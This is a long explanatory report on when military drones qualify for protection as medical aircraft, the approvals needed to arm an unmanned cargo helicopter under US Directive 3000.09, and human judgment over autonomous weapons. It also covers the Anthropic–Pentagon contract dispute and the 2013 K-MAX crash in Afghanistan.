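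When an aircraft carries ammunition out and a casualty back, the outward flight is military. The return is harder to classify. The Protocol sets no minimum period for a medical assignment, so a commander could assign the aircraft to medical work as soon as the soldiers finish unloading. On a literal reading, that may be enough to give the return flight medical status. But if the aircraft shuttles all night, medical status on each return leg would also protect a supply drone going to fetch more ammunition, which comes close to the forbidden military advantage. An enemy who has just watched the aircraft deliver mortar bombs is also unlikely to believe it has become medical because a blue light comes on at the pad. It is safer to treat the whole trip as military. A commander who wants legal protection for the return should assign the aircraft to medical work before it leaves the depot and send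 it out empty or with medical supplies. Either way, the casualty is protected as a wounded person.

A drone previously used as a bomber can still qualify for legal protection when it is reassigned for a single rescue. The unit must remove all weapons before the assignment begins. It should also remove the release gear, because an enemy inspector could reasonably take it for armament. The drone must then do only medical work until the assignment ends.

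An armed escort complicates a medical flight's claim to protection. The First Geneva Convention lets armed sentries or an escort guard a medical unit on the ground, and Article 35 gives medical transports the same protection as mobile units, but the separate article on aircraft does not mention escorts. Armed drones flying alongside have no medical protection, and they make the rescue look like a raid. Decoys and camouflage are lawful ruses as long as the decoys are not made to look medical. A rescue that relies on them may still be the right choice, but it gives the enemy little chance to recognise the aircraft as medical. The patient is protected regardless of what the drone was used for before or will be used for next.

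**A dedicated drone with a navigation camera and a jammer.** A dedicated drone such as StarGate has the clearest claim to exclusive use. Article 28 permits equipment "intended solely" to help with navigation, communication or identification, so the camera is acceptable if the force uses it only for those purposes. A supervisor who sees a mortar position on the approach may steer around it, but if she passes its coordinates to the artillery, the flight has collected intelligence. The unit should therefore keep the video away from its intelligence staff and delete recordings it doesn't need for safety.

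A unit with a thermal camera may be tempted to use it to look for other casualties. *The Juridical Status of Medical Aircraft Under the Conventional Laws of War* reports that before the First World War, writers noted how many men died because nobody could find them after a battle, and that one proposal was to put lights on aircraft or balloons. A thermal camera can also find healthy soldiers, and the Protocol bans medical aircraft from searching for casualties over the contact zone or enemy-held land unless the enemy agrees beforehand.

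The jammer is the weakest part of the claim to medical status. A receiver that resists jamming is navigation equipment, but a transmitter that blocks enemy signals is not on the permitted list. Although a jammer protects the patient, as a medic's pistol does, it may also cut radio links unrelated to the flight and so help friendly troops nearby. Unless the enemy agrees to the jammer, the commander should assume that carrying it forfeits the claim. Where the enemy uses drones to hunt rescuers, he may reasonably keep the jammer and give up the claim, because the patient will probably be safer. The patient keeps his own legal protection in that case.

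### Recognising the flight

An enemy who sees a heavy drone cannot tell whether it carries casualties, water or bombs. The rule that presumes civilian use in cases of doubt is unlikely to help, because it applies to objects normally used for civilian purposes, and a military heavy-lift drone is not normally used that way.

Small aircraft also have little room for an emblem. In good light, a person with normal eyesight can read a shape only if it spans at least about five arcminutes (a twelfth of a degree), so a red cross 30 centimetres high is legible only within about 200 metres. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 12 seconds, and a gunner who hunts drones will usually fire before it gets that close.

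The Protocol's identification rules also provide for signals other than the emblem, such as a blue light. An aircraft on temporary medical duty may use these signals without an emblem if there is no time to paint one or no room for it on the airframe. According to the ICRC edition, the rules "do not in and of themselves establish the right to protection", so a supply drone does not become a medical aircraft by showing a blue light.

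| Remedy | How it helps | Risk of abuse | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emblem | Visible close up; black primer under the red can help infrared cameras | Anyone can paint one | Makes the drone easier to see |
| Flashing blue light | Reserved among aircraft for medical ones; 60 to 100 flashes a minute recommended | Any drone can carry one | Position, especially at night |
| Radio message | States position, route, times and type of aircraft | An enemy can forge it | Route and probable destination |
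| Transponder with a notified code | Air-defence radar can identify the flight | Another aircraft can copy the code | A continuous track |
| Notified route | Commanders can warn their units in advance | A force could hide a supply flight in the corridor | The pick-up point and time |
| Separate fleet | A distinctive shape becomes familiar | One ammunition delivery casts doubt on every aircraft | Possibly the location of medical sites |

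A transponder may protect a medical flight from a missile battery with the right radar equipment, but a soldier with a machine gun or the pilot of a small attack drone cannot read its code. The soldier can see a blue light, but how far he should trust it depends on how often the other side cheats. Suppose, as an invented example, that five of every 1,000 heavy-drone flights in a sector carry casualties and that all five show the light. If 2 per cent of the other flights also show it, only about one in five lit drones is medical. If only one other flight shows it, five in six are. A small amount of cheating can therefore ruin the signal for both sides.

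The Protocol prohibits any improper use of the emblem. Using it to win an enemy's trust and then kill, injure or capture them is perfidy, and doing so wilfully is a war crime if it causes death or serious injury. Punishment comes late, if at all, so it gives a gunner under attack little reason to trust the next aircraft that shows a blue light.

Notified routes deal with the problem more directly. Under Article 29, a request for agreement must state the number of aircraft, their flight plans and their means of identification. The other side must answer as rapidly as possible and may suggest an alternative, and both sides must pass any agreement to the units concerned. But the enemy then learns where a wounded man is waiting and when the aircraft will come, and an enemy that already hunts rescue drones could use the notice to set an ambush. Planners can reduce the harm by having him picked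 up away from his fighting position and ending the notified route at an exchange point instead of the field hospital.

Another solution, under Article 15 of the First Convention, is a local ceasefire to remove the wounded. A half-hour ceasefire would protect even a borrowed supply drone, and the gunner would only need to know not to shoot. This depends on commanders being able to talk to each other and keeping their word.

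A separate fleet is the best long-term signal, provided that the force never uses it for anything else. Even forces that have one face pressure to give it up. *For Humanity's Sake, Keep Red Crosses on Medevac Helicopters*, a War on the Rocks article by a US Army medical evacuation pilot, describes calls within the military to remove the crosses so that the helicopters can carry weapons, or to abandon dedicated aircraft. The pressure will probably be stronger for drones, because an idle evacuation drone can easily carry ammunition.

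A force may also decide to conceal a medical flight. Under the Protocol, a medical aircraft can keep its status without displaying an emblem, but an enemy who shoots it down has probably not broken the law if they had no reasonable way to recognise it. A commander who chooses concealment should plan the flight as if it had no legal protection.

### Checks before calling a flight medical

Article 82 of the Protocol requires armed forces to make legal advisers available to commanders. A unit should go through these checks with an adviser before it needs a rescue, because nobody will have time to read treaties once someone is wounded.

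1. **Treaty.** Do both sides accept the Protocol, or does protection depend on an agreed flight under the 1949 Convention?
2. **Assignment.** Has an authority with the power to do so assigned this aircraft to medical work only, with a written start and end?
3. **Load.** Does everything on board, on both the outward and return legs, fall within the medical categories?
4. **Equipment.** Has someone inspected the aircraft for weapons, release gear, intelligence sensors, jammers and self-destruct charges? Who receives the camera picture?
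5. **Route.** Who controls the ground under each part of it, and has the enemy agreed where agreement is necessary?
6. **Recognition.** Which signals can the enemy units along the route actually see or receive? Do friendly air defences know about the flight?
7. **Orders to land.** Can the aircraft receive and obey one, including after a lost link, and can it take off again after inspection?
8. **Return to other work.** Who will remove the emblem and disable the medical signals before the aircraft next carries military cargo?

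If the flight fails the assignment, load or equipment check, the commander should not call it medical or use the emblem. He may still send the aircraft as an ordinary military flight if that gives the casualty his best chance, but he should allow for enemy fire when he estimates the chance of losing the aircraft.

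## Approving weapons on an unmanned transport aircraft

An aircraft fitted with weapons cannot fly as a medical aircraft, and fitting them requires a separate series of approvals. The number of approvals depends on what "armed" means. A cargo helicopter might carry crates of mortar bombs, launch smaller drones, fire a missile at a target that a person has chosen, or search for and attack targets by itself. The same aircraft could do all four, but approval for one use does not cover the others.

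| Change | Approvals on top of the cargo approval | Senior review under US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying ammunition as cargo | Explosives safety; airworthiness with that cargo | None, because the aircraft is still unarmed |
| Launching other drones | Airworthiness for carriage and launch; approval of the launched drone; weapons safety and legal review if the drone attacks | Depends on who or what selects the launched drone's targets |
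| Releasing a weapon on a human command | Airworthiness with the weapon fitted; weapons safety; legal review; weapon testing; operator training | None if a person selects the target in every mode |
| Selecting and attacking targets without further human action | All of the above, with tests of how the software selects targets | Twice, unless an exemption or earlier approval applies |

Crated ammunition is still cargo. The airworthiness authority has to decide whether the aircraft's restraints and electrical system are suitable for explosives, and an explosives safety officer limits the quantity and keeps people on the ground at a safe distance. That distance grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive mass, so eight times as much explosive needs about twice the distance. A ridge post may not have enough room if its soldiers live beside the only ground flat enough for a landing.

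Equipping a helicopter to launch a drone changes the aircraft, even if the drone carries only a camera. Engineers have to show that the drone will clear the rotors and that the helicopter can land safely if the drone gets stuck. If the drone carries an explosive, the approver also has to find out who chooses its target. That choice may be made long after launch and far from the helicopter.

A mechanism that drops supplies can look much like one that drops bombs, so inspecting the hardware may not show which approval applies. The approval should therefore name the permitted loads, and the unit's orders should match it.

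### How far the roles have merged

Ukrainian heavy drones have gone furthest in combining supply with attack. Crews use multi-rotor types such as the Vampire both to drop bombs and to take food and ammunition to forward posts, and the converted Ayudag-6 has also carried a casualty. A remote pilot normally decides where the bombs fall, so these missions do not show that a cargo drone can safely choose its own targets.

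American helicopters are mostly at the stage of trials and proposals. In 2020 tests, the US Army launched Altius drones from a crewed Black Hawk. Sikorsky promotes its cockpitless U-Hawk partly as a missile carrier, which could mean delivering missiles to a launcher on the ground or firing them in flight. In July 2026, *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Anduril was working on an autonomous tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to cruise. A "wingman" might scout, jam radios, carry supplies or shoot, so the term does not establish that the aircraft will be armed.

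The Indian Army's technology roadmap of April 2026 separates logistics drones from weapons. It sorts 30 types of unmanned aircraft into five categories, according to ETV Bharat's *Army Unveils Technology Roadmap For Unmanned Aerial Systems, Loitering Munitions* (2026). Six types are loitering munitions, which circle until they find or receive a target and then dive into it, and two are logistics drones. The others are for surveillance, air defence and "special" roles. The army uses the roadmap to tell industry what it expects to need, so the list is not evidence that any of these aircraft are in service. The separate categories help an approver because a proposal to arm a logistics drone would visibly move it from one category to another.

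CBS News (2026) reported seeing drones carrying explosives and a prototype quadcopter carrying a nine-millimetre rifle at African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco with 30 partner nations. Companies were showing their products to soldiers there, so the rifle drone's presence does not mean the Army has approved it for combat.

| Aircraft or programme | Roles | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian heavy drones such as the Vampire | Bombing and supply | Armed, in service |
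| Black Hawk with Altius drones | Transport and drone launch | Tested with a crew aboard |
| Sikorsky U-Hawk | Cargo, ground robots, missiles | Manufacturer's proposal |
| Anduril tiltrotor | Companion to Army helicopters | Proposal; weapons unconfirmed |
| Indian roadmap | Attack and logistics in separate categories | Stated requirements |
| Quadcopter with a rifle | Attack | Prototype |

The US Army now plans for autonomous weapons and resupply together. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes Army guidance of 1 October 2026 that calls for faster fielding of autonomous systems by fiscal year 2028, including "fires" (artillery, rockets and missiles) and resupply by watercraft. The guidance also gives one executive authority over buying autonomous systems. That should make it easier to reuse a supply vehicle's software on an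 armed one, and approvers should expect requests to do so.

### Which edition of the directive applies

For American forces, the main policy on these requests is Directive 3000.09. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Defense's January 2023 update was still the latest when President Trump ordered a new version on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains that order and also requires a review of the directive every year.

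The 90-day deadline for the new version passed on 3 September 2026. The order did not change the directive, and public reporting to early December does not confirm a new edition. The 2023 text is therefore the one to use, unless the department's directives website shows a newer one. Because of the annual reviews, an approval should also record which edition was used. A helicopter that takes several years to develop could pass its first review under one edition and its second under another.

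A bill before the U.S. Congress would make the directive's requirement for human judgment in autonomous weapons a legal duty of the Secretary of Defense. The bill defines the use of force as kinetic, or physical, force only, while the directive also covers non-kinetic force, so a drone that attacks by jamming could be covered by the directive but not by the bill.

### One cargo helicopter under Directive 3000.09

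Suppose the US Army owns a converted medium helicopter that it has approved only for cargo, and a programme office wants to arm it in stages.

The helicopter is an unarmed platform while it carries water or crated mortar bombs, so the directive does not apply. The 2023 text does not define "unarmed", so it is unclear whether a helicopter with empty missile mounts and targeting software qualifies. The office should settle this early, because the first senior review comes before formal development. According to the Department of Defense, the service can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of officials who support the reviewers, whether a design needs review.

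In the second stage, the office adds a guided missile. An operator on the ground picks one vehicle on her screen as the target and orders the launch. The helicopter is now part of a semi-autonomous weapon system and comes under the directive. It needs testing and legal review, but no senior review unless one of its modes is meant to work autonomously. The department wants a written record that no mode is meant to do so, both before formal development and before fielding.

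If an office plans to drop simple bombs instead, the directive's exclusion for unguided munitions covers the bombs. The directive probably still applies to the aircraft and any software that helps aim the bombs, because its stated purpose includes armed platforms that people operate remotely.

#### What human judgment requires

Every weapon system under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this requires neither manual control nor a human in the loop. People have to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, after assessing the place where it will operate. A commander may have exercised enough judgment if he studies the valley, concludes that only enemy vehicles will use its road that night and sends the helicopter, even if it attacks without his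 approval. A unit that wants a person to approve every shot has to write that into its orders.

The supporting requirements are easier to test. A weapon system must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get more input from the operator. If the commander allows 20 minutes along two kilometres of road and the target drives beyond that stretch, the helicopter must break off the attack or get more input. If the link is down, it must break off, regardless of the lost-link procedure chosen for its cargo flights.

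The operator's screen must show which actions she performs and which the system performs, display the system's status, and give her clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers can check this by moving a practice target or cutting the link partway through an attack. The department counts jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of "failure", so a programme must include them in its tests.

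#### When software chooses the target

In the third stage, the office wants the helicopter to attack any enemy armoured vehicle it finds along the road. The operator has approved a type of target, but the directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a "specific target group", not a general class or a particular model of tank. The new mode would therefore make the helicopter an autonomous weapon system. It would need senior review even if the unit expected to leave the mode switched off, because the rule covers systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

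It is less clear who selected the target when a group changes after the operator chooses it. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives and it searches for individual tanks nearby, it is uncertain whether the operator's original choice still covers them. For the helicopter, the cautious option is to end its permission to attack when the formation breaks up. Some real targets will escape, but otherwise the software decides which vehicles belonged to the group, which is very close to selecting the target.

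Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and three again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
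| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations with the interface, training and procedures show that it works |
| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action | Completed tests cover them, and engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly |
| Legal review | Preliminary review complete | Full review complete |
| After approval | No check yet | Monitoring is in place for changes in use, data and surroundings |

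For a major acquisition programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the department commits to developing a design. For other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the risk-reduction phase. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the department bought it. Sending two prototypes to a war counts as fielding and requires the second review, even if the programme office calls the deployment a trial. Firing the missile on a test range or at an exercise such as African Lion does not count as fielding.

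#### Exemptions, later changes and waivers

The office may also want a gun that shoots down drones attacking the helicopter. An autonomous gun needs no senior review if an operator supervises it and it selects only equipment as targets. This exemption does not cover a gun that fires at the soldier launching the drones.

The exemption for operator-supervised weapons may not cover this aircraft's gun if it keeps firing after the link fails, because the operator can no longer intervene. If the helicopter carries troops, a second exemption may apply, for defending platforms with people on board, but it covers only time-critical or saturation attacks (those that leave very little time to respond or come in large numbers). The office should state which exemption it relies on and ensure that the gun meets its terms in every mode.

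A senior approval covers the uses that the reviewers examined. A variant needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Moving the helicopter from an empty valley to a town would probably require a new review, even if the code stayed the same. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must also prevent unapproved uses, so a unit may not add to the target list just because the software allows it.

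When there is an urgent military need, one of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive senior review. The separate requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review elsewhere in the directive still apply after a waiver. An approver who receives a waiver should still ask for evidence that those requirements have been met.

The officials responsible for these reviews could also change. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new command for unmanned systems to begin operating by October 2027. Under those plans, the Defense Secretary would delegate authority to the command if Congress does not legislate. The officials in the table remain responsible for the directive's reviews until the Secretary formally reassigns them.

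#### Whether the directive is strict enough

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that it does. When the department published the 2023 edition, Michael Horowitz, who ran its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed but criticized that. It acknowledged that the department was serious about having a process, but judged the process inadequate for the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks.

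A recent survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives some support to the worry that good procedures may have weak follow-up. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. The division that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The ten projects included surveillance and decision tools, and some were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that reviewers have let unsafe weapons through, but it is a good reason to ask who, by name, will monitor the helicopter.

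### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the Protocol, but Department of Defense policy requires legal review of the acquisition or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems.

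A missile that lawyers approved years ago for crewed helicopters may need another legal review before it is used on an unmanned cargo helicopter. The warhead is the same, but on the crewed helicopter a pilot looked at the target before firing. If software now does part of that work, the lawyers need to know how often it confuses a tank with a tractor, and in what weather and terrain. A description of the warhead is not enough for them to judge whether users can direct the weapon at a military target.

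The review establishes only whether the weapon can be used lawfully. The commander must still apply the law to each attack by distinguishing military targets from civilians, avoiding excessive civilian harm and taking precautions. Article 36 does not require a state to disclose its review, so outsiders usually cannot check its quality. An approver inside the force should read the conditions attached to the review, because a finding that the weapon is lawful "against vehicles in open country" does not cover its use in a town.

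Legal review is separate from weapons safety review, which checks whether the weapon might go off on the pad or harm its own side. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sped up both reviews for counter-drone weapons in September 2026. Lawyers should finish within ten days of receiving the information they need, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The helicopter's defensive gun might qualify for this faster process, but its missile would not. But moving a gun from a truck to a helicopter looks like a material change, since the gun will fire near rotors and down towards friendly troops.

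### British policy and the talks in Geneva

The United Kingdom is a party to the Protocol, so Article 36 binds it directly. The Cove traces its standard of "appropriate human oversight" to the November 2024 edition of Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules for AI. Wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context.

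Britain's 2022 defence AI policy is stricter than the American directive in one respect. It requires human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, whereas the directive requires a design that allows human judgment and sends the harder cases to senior officials. But the British policy counts both real-time supervision and limits set beforehand as involvement. Under either policy, a commander could perhaps send the helicopter to attack vehicles on a fixed stretch of road for 20 minutes. A British approver would have to explain why those limits amounted to meaningful control, while an American programme would need its two senior approvals.

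States have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that an expert group had a mandate to prepare recommendations for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. When the group's first session of the year ended on 6 March, delegations still disagreed sharply. Several wanted a binding requirement for context-appropriate human judgment and control. Just Security attributes much of the slow progress to disagreement over how to define a lethal autonomous weapon.

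These accounts predate the November conference, so an approver has to check the final document for what the conference decided. Any new treaty rule could not have taken effect immediately, because a protocol to the Convention enters into force six months after 20 states accept it, and it binds only the states that accept it. The earliest a new protocol could take effect is May 2027, so an armed helicopter up for approval before then has to meet existing law and national policy.

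### Jamming and speed

The best practical reason for letting a weapon choose its target is that the enemy may cut the link to its operator. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons are expected to be able to work where communications are poor or absent. According to Just Security, the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. That account comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has good access to wreckage but serves a party to the war.

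A weapon can keep working through jamming without choosing its own target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones had software to keep them flying if they lost the signal. This approach works well against parked aircraft, but less well if the target moves or if jamming begins before the operator can see the target. For an armed cargo helicopter, jamming is a strong reason to automate navigation but a weaker reason to automate target selection, because the helicopter can usually return to base and try again.

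Speed is the other main argument for removing human approval. During the African Lion exercise, officers used software from the American company Palantir to choose a target and order an artillery strike. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that the decision took three minutes, when it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. But a person still approved the target, so the gain came from handling information faster. If that approval took 30 seconds, removing it would save little time compared with the roughly two or three hours the software had already saved.

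A half-minute delay matters in self-defence. Suppose the helicopter detects an attacking drone 450 metres away, and a supervisor needs 12 seconds to receive the picture, decide and reply. A drone flying at 30 metres per second arrives in 15 seconds, which leaves three seconds to fire. At 45 metres per second, it arrives in ten seconds, two seconds before her reply. The directive's exemption for defending unmanned vehicles makes sense in such cases, but the same reasoning does not justify automating an attack on a truck parked ten kilometres away.

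American doctrine nevertheless leaves room for going further. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting publication that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The publication foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor, and says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". General Dagvin Anderson, who heads US Africa Command, made a similar argument to CBS News. He called the idea of AI taking over lethal responsibilities "ghoulish", but thought it foolish not to adopt the technology when adversaries would. His argument supports having such weapons available but doesn't show which aircraft should carry them, and a supply helicopter seems a poor first choice.

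### Misidentification and weak control

Even accurate software will often attack the wrong target if real targets are rare. Take an invented example in which 2,000 trucks use a road and 100 of them are military. The software recognises 95 per cent of the military trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian ones for military. It therefore flags 95 military trucks and 38 civilian ones. If it attacked every truck it flagged, more than a quarter of its attacks would hit civilian trucks. An approver therefore needs to know the traffic on the road as well as the software's accuracy.

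A human check helps only if the person does more than agree. If the supervisor catches 30 of the 38 mistakes and approves all the military trucks, about one attack in 13 hits a civilian. If she catches only four, the rate is still about one in four. She may catch very few if she has seconds for each decision and sees only the software's label and a blurred picture. The decision at African Lion took three minutes, but it's impossible to tell from the time alone whether it was a careful check or a reflex.

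Supporters of wider autonomy reply that frightened, tired people also misidentify targets. An unmanned helicopter can wait for a better look because it has no crew to protect, and engineers can test its software on thousands of scenes. For some narrow tasks, software may well prove more reliable than a person. But test scenes only sample the real world, and an enemy who learns how the software identifies targets can build decoys. A software error may also affect the whole fleet on the same night, rather than a single aircraft as a pilot's bad habit would.

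It can also be hard to establish after an attack how much control anyone had. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. According to Just Security, some analysts thought the drone had attacked convoys and retreating fighters on its own, because it had no data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a person is meant to carry out its strikes. A drone that can attack with or without an operator leaves little evidence of which mode it used unless it keeps a record. Approval of an armed helicopter should therefore require a protected log of who or what selected each target.

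Official assurances do not settle whether a human will always approve the use of weapons. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may well describe current practice, but the revised doctrine outlines a different approach for the future. Hegseth told senators on 30 April 2026 that AI would not make lethal battlefield decisions, but did not directly answer when they asked whether that would always be so. Leonguerrero told CBS News that systems able to decide when to fire without a human in the loop already exist, but would not say whether anyone had used them in a real operation.

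African Lion also shows how easily people confuse the case for unmanned vehicles with the case for autonomous weapons. First Lieutenant Vincent Gasparri estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 people in one drill, in work as dangerous as breaching enemy defences. That is a strong argument for sending a robot first. The robot drove itself, but a person fired its machine gun by remote control, so the drill kept soldiers out of danger without letting software decide whom to shoot. The manufacturer says it could automate the gun later, but that change would need its own approval.

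### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military uses Claude, a language model made by the American AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon had adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. In early 2026, according to Arms Control Today, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

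The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that President Trump responded on 27 February by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors from working with the company. Yet at African Lion that spring, military and industry sources told CBS News that Claude was still part of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for sorting battlefield data, letting staff ask questions in plain English.

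The government has a serious argument for its position. Commanders, unlike suppliers, answer to elected leaders, and troops could die if a company switched off a system during an operation. The White House's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

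Anthropic's position is stronger where the law sets no limit. "Any lawful use" includes autonomous weapons, since American policy does not prohibit them, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that governs them. A limit in the contract would still apply after a rewrite, and President Trump ordered one that June, after the dispute had begun. If the Pentagon is right that its AI does not select targets autonomously, the limit would also have had little effect on its operations at the time. The Pentagon could answer that it does not want to negotiate with a supplier each time its needs change. The dispute is therefore mainly about who may set limits on future weapons, and the use of Claude at African Lion, where a person approved the target, does not prove either side right.

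The company that makes a cargo helicopter's software may have agreed to supply it only for carrying cargo. The programme office should read the licence before it designs an armed version, and find out whether the supplier can change or disable the software remotely.

The office should also review targeting software that runs outside the aircraft. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a separate weapon system. Under the 2023 directive, software may suggest targets without making a weapon autonomous, provided that the operator keeps control over the selection. If a distant system sends the helicopter's operator one target at a time and she has no independent view of it, she may not really control the selection. The approval should name the targeting software and its version, wherever it runs, and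 state what the operator must be able to see before she fires.

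## Assigning command and accountability

Before an unmanned aircraft takes off, the force has to assign responsibility for sending it, watching it and stopping it if necessary. On a crewed helicopter, the pilot in command answers for much of this. If an unmanned aircraft attacks the wrong truck or drops its cargo on the platoon it was supplying, its approval may list the software version and permitted loads, but investigators will also ask who held each of these duties.

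### Who decides for each load

In the table, "Rule" marks an entry that comes from a treaty or US policy. "Inferred" marks an entry that follows from the dangers of the load, and a force would have to write that entry into its own orders.

| | Cargo | Troops | A casualty | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the flight | Inferred: the tasking authority | Inferred: the tasking authority, at a higher level than for cargo | Inferred: the tasking authority, on a medical officer's advice. Rule: a competent authority must assign the aircraft to medical work if it is to have medical protection | Inferred: a commander with authority to order attacks, not just supply flights |
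| Who accepts the risk | Inferred: the tasking authority, for the aircraft and people below | Inferred: the tasking authority, who tells the troops that no crew is aboard | Inferred: the tasking authority, for the aircraft and its support teams; the casualty, for himself, if he can consent | Rule: the commander weighs civilian harm in each attack; in the US, senior officials first approve most autonomous weapons |
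| Who can abort | Inferred: the supervisor, a soldier at the pad, or the software for physical hazards | Inferred: the supervisor or the trained soldier in the cabin | Inferred: the supervisor, with medical advice by radio. Rule: a medical aircraft obeys an enemy's lawful order to land | Rule: the force cancels an attack once it is clear that the target is not military. Inferred: the supervisor can do this without asking permission |
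| Lost link | Inferred: continue through known gaps, otherwise hold and return | Inferred: fly to a stored site that the cabin soldier selects; never ditch | Inferred: fly to a reachable site with medics | Rule (US): stop an attack that would exceed the set time or area. Inferred: select no new target and return |
| What to record | Inferred: load, route, software version, commands and wind | Inferred: the same, with names, seats and orders from the cabin | Inferred: the same, with consent or the reason for flying without it, treatment and handover time | Inferred: the same, with who or what selected each target and what the operator saw |

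Hardly any of these rules cover cargo or troops, so a unit's own orders must supply nearly everything in those two columns. The orders must also change during some missions. If an aircraft takes ammunition to the ridge and brings a casualty back, someone at the pad must replace the cargo lost-link rule before the aircraft leaves.

### The K-MAX crash of June 2013

The crash of a K-MAX, the best-known loss of an unmanned military cargo helicopter, shows how many people can have a part in one accident. NAVAIR's *Cargo UAS to deploy, keeping trucks off the road* names Rear Admiral Bill Shannon, who ran the Navy's programmes for unmanned aviation and strike weapons, as the official who approved the K-MAX's six-month deployment to Afghanistan. The Navy's operational test force had just reported favourably on a trial in Arizona in August 2011.

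By May 2013 the K-MAX had been in Afghanistan for about 18 months. AFCEA's *Unmanned Cargo System Faces Uncertain Future Following Afghanistan Deployment* reports that the Marines had extended the deployment indefinitely, added fuel tanks and begun to bring cargo back from outposts as well as deliver it. On 1 May Major Daniel Lindblom, the squadron's operations officer, told reporters that the aircraft had performed superbly. He also wanted an onboard camera to show the drop zone or the cargo.

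Five weeks later, on 5 June, one of the two helicopters crashed near Camp Leatherneck in Helmand. FlightGlobal reported that it was close to the end of a supply flight and that nobody was hurt. A Marine spokesman quoted in KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013) said the helicopter was flying autonomously to a predetermined location, without input from a pilot.

According to later accounts of the accident investigation, the helicopter met a tailwind during the delivery, when the crew had expected a headwind, and began to oscillate. The operators tried to steady it using the weathervane effect, the tendency of an aircraft to turn its nose into the wind. But its 2,000-pound (910 kg) load started to swing, which made the oscillation worse, and the helicopter hit the ground. Its programming could not handle these conditions, so it needed a person to regain control.

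The investigators ruled out mechanical failure and pilot error. They also concluded that the crash could have been prevented if the pilots had intervened earlier and the mission planners had received updated weather reports. These findings are compatible because an operator can miss the moment to intervene without being at fault if nobody has taught her to recognise it or given her a view of the load.

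She may also have very little time. A load on a sling of length L swings with a period of about

T = 2π√(L/g)

On a 15-metre sling, one full swing takes just under eight seconds. If each swing is 50 percent larger than the last, an angle of 5 degrees grows to 25 degrees in four swings, or about half a minute. These figures are illustrative, not measurements from the crash. They suggest that a supervisor who learns of the problem from the helicopter's movements, instead of from a camera on the load, could lose most of the time she has to correct it.

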